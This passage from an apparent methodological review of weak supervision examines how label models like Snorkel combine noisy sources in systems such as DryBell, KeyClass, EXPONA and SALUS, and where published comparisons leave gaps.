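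The third classifier detects events on Google's platforms in real time and was trained on labels from 140 sources. It found 58% more events of interest than a network trained on labels from a "logical OR" rule, which marks an event as positive if any source does. This is a weak baseline. If 140 independent sources each wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary events, the rule would mislabel 76% of those events. The paper also calls the baseline an "unweighted combination", but it isn't a majority vote, so the result doesn't show how much estimated accuracies would improve on one.

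### Keyword rules and clinical notes

Gao and colleagues developed KeyClass to assign diagnosis categories to hospital discharge notes without hand-labelled notes. KeyClass matches frequent words and phrases to the category whose description is closest in meaning, and uses each match as a keyword rule. Snorkel combines the rules' votes into labels. A classifier then trains on the most confident labels before self-training on all the notes.

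They compared majority vote with data programming on four general text datasets, but only by the accuracy of the labels:

| | AG News | DBpedia | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | 69.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| Data programming labels | 73.1 | 63.8 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Classifier trained on data programming labels | 84.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| The same classifier after self-training | 86.7 | 95.1 | 89.5 | 94.1 |

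Majority vote gives better labels than data programming on IMDb and Amazon, but worse labels on the other two datasets. Gao and colleagues report no classifier trained on majority-vote labels, so it is unknown whether the 7.2-point difference on Amazon affected the classifier. Amazon has the least accurate data programming labels but the second most accurate final classifier. The label scores cover all training examples, whereas classifier training starts with only the most confidently labeled ones.

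On the clinical notes, KeyClass reached an F1 of 62.5. FasTag, an earlier neural network trained on human-assigned codes, reached 67.8. When Gao and colleagues trained FasTag on KeyClass's labels, it scored 52.5. The 10-point difference between the two classifiers trained on the same weak labels probably comes mostly from KeyClass's language model, which was pretrained on clinical text.

The average also hides near-total failures in some categories. For conditions around birth, which appear in 9.3% of notes, KeyClass has an F1 of zero and the supervised FasTag scores 97.1. For tumours, the scores are 3.1 and 65.6. FasTag's scores show that the notes contain enough information to recognise these categories, so the keyword rules or the merged labels probably cause KeyClass's failures.

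The label model may be part of the problem because it divides a total probability of 1 among the 19 categories, while a note belongs to nearly six of them on average. If six categories were equally well supported, each would get a probability of only about 0.17. Gao and colleagues didn't try another label model on the clinical notes, so the effect of this misspecification is unknown.

### Automatically generated sources

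In EXPONA, Lam and colleagues generate up to 60 sources for most tasks. A third are rules written by a language model, a third are classifiers that use word counts, and a third are classifiers that use text embeddings. Snorkel merges their votes into labels, and a small neural network learns from those labels.

This network scores lower than the merged labels on nine of the eleven datasets. On Massive, the labels have a coverage-adjusted F1 of 68.0 and the network scores 57.5. The two scores use different examples, but the result still contrasts sharply with Snorkel's early applications. EXPONA's sources vote on nearly every example, and many are already text classifiers, so the end model has less room to improve on their labels.

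EXPONA also filters its sources, which leaves a label model less room to improve on majority vote. It uses a small labelled set to discard any source that is less than 90% as accurate as the best source of the same type. If the best source is 80% accurate, the others of its type must be at least 72% accurate. With two classes and three such sources whose errors are independent, the best weighted vote is the same as majority vote, as in the earlier example with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7.

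Using GPT-5 instead of the small model Gemma 3 4B to write the rules raised the end model's F1 on IMDb by 3.9 points. The choice of label model had hardly mattered on this dataset in the earlier comparison.

A classifier can achieve much of EXPONA's performance without weak supervision. When trained directly on the small labelled set, about 1.5% of the data on most datasets, it came within 2.2 points of EXPONA on the median dataset and matched it on one. EXPONA led by much more only on YouTube comments (16 points) and financial texts (11 points).

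### Confident labels in a benchmark audit

SALUS, Zhou and colleagues' system for finding wrong reference answers in database-query benchmarks, uses four language models and 44 sources. It trains small models on Snorkel's 250 most confident labels of each class to predict which language model to trust, based on features such as the number of tables in the reference query. A final model combines these predictions with the language models' verdicts, whereas an ordinary end model would use only the features.

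Zhou and colleagues measured F1 on two overlapping sets of tasks that people had checked:

| Method | 298 selected tasks | 200 random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the four language models | 89.0 | 78.4 |
| Snorkel's merged labels | 89.0 | 80.3 |
| SALUS | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| SALUS, trained without the test tasks | 89.6 | 82.2 |

The trained models improve on the merged labels by 3.0 and 5.3 points. Most of this gain disappears when the weak labels of the test tasks are left out of training, although leaving them out also changes which examples are available. Snorkel is the only label model in the study. The majority vote in the table combines four language models rather than 44 sources, so comparing it with Snorkel doesn't isolate the effect of Snorkel's weights.

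One of the 44 sources is the majority vote of the other 43. Removing it changed only four of Snorkel's 1,534 hard labels, but SALUS's F1 on the selected tasks fell from 91.9 to 89.8, or about seven more mistakes. This is probably because small changes in the soft labels altered which examples had soft labels confident enough for training.

Zhou and colleagues argue that different types of source provide complementary evidence, because votes from different types have an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.57 within a type. But correlation also depends on accuracy, since sources that are usually right usually agree. With balanced classes, two independent sources that are each 80% accurate have a correlation of 0.36. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.08 would mean accuracies of about 64%, so the low correlation could indicate weak sources as well as complementary ones.

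### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some deployed systems avoid voting among language models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production system that accepts a model's label if the model is confident and otherwise asks one or two people. Its developers decided against adding more models because a second or third often gave the same label as the first.

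A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models is 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reaches 90.5%. When models miss a question, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A label model could match the best model by following its answers, but it would first have to identify that model using accuracy estimates, which shared errors distort. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such models agree more often when both are wrong.

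A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. In *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images*, Tousi, Farag and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find temporary erosion channels in farmland. They report accuracies of 61%, 57% and 65% for three ways of questioning vision-language models, two of which use the same model. Snorkel's merged labels were 64% accurate, slightly below the best source, but the classifier trained on them reached 70%. If the sources' errors were independent, the best weighted vote would be the same as majority vote and only 66% accurate, so better accuracy estimates could have added little.

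Weighting can help more when models' success rates differ widely. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined verdicts from 33 models whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Their system improved on an unweighted average by 17.1%, but it also discarded poor models and put the scores on a common scale, so weighting may not explain the whole gain.

Another option is to estimate the weights from hand labels. The system in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) fits its merging model to a small annotated dataset, then labels hundreds of millions of items.

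### What published results leave out

The applied systems differ in how much of the chain they measure:

| System | End model trained? | Merged labels scored? | Merging method varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Yes | Four of six tasks | Equal or estimated weights |
| DryBell | Yes | Two of three tasks | Equal or estimated weights on two tasks, logical OR on the third |
| KeyClass | Yes | General datasets only | In label scores only |
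| EXPONA | Yes | Yes | Five label models on three datasets |
| SALUS | Yes, with the language models' verdicts as extra input | Yes | No |
| Gully detection | Yes | Yes | No |

Like the earlier experiments and benchmarks, the comparisons of equal and estimated weights don't isolate the effect of errors in the estimated accuracies. They also start from sources that developers have already improved. At Google, engineers used the estimated accuracies to find poor sources, which they then fixed or removed. A later comparison of weights doesn't measure this benefit of the label model because both classifiers are trained on labels from the improved sources.

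Published applications are probably more successful than typical ones. A team whose label model reversed the classes would normally notice and either fix the problem or abandon the project, and neither outcome is likely to appear in a paper. These reports therefore can't show how often label-model errors cause serious failures in practice.
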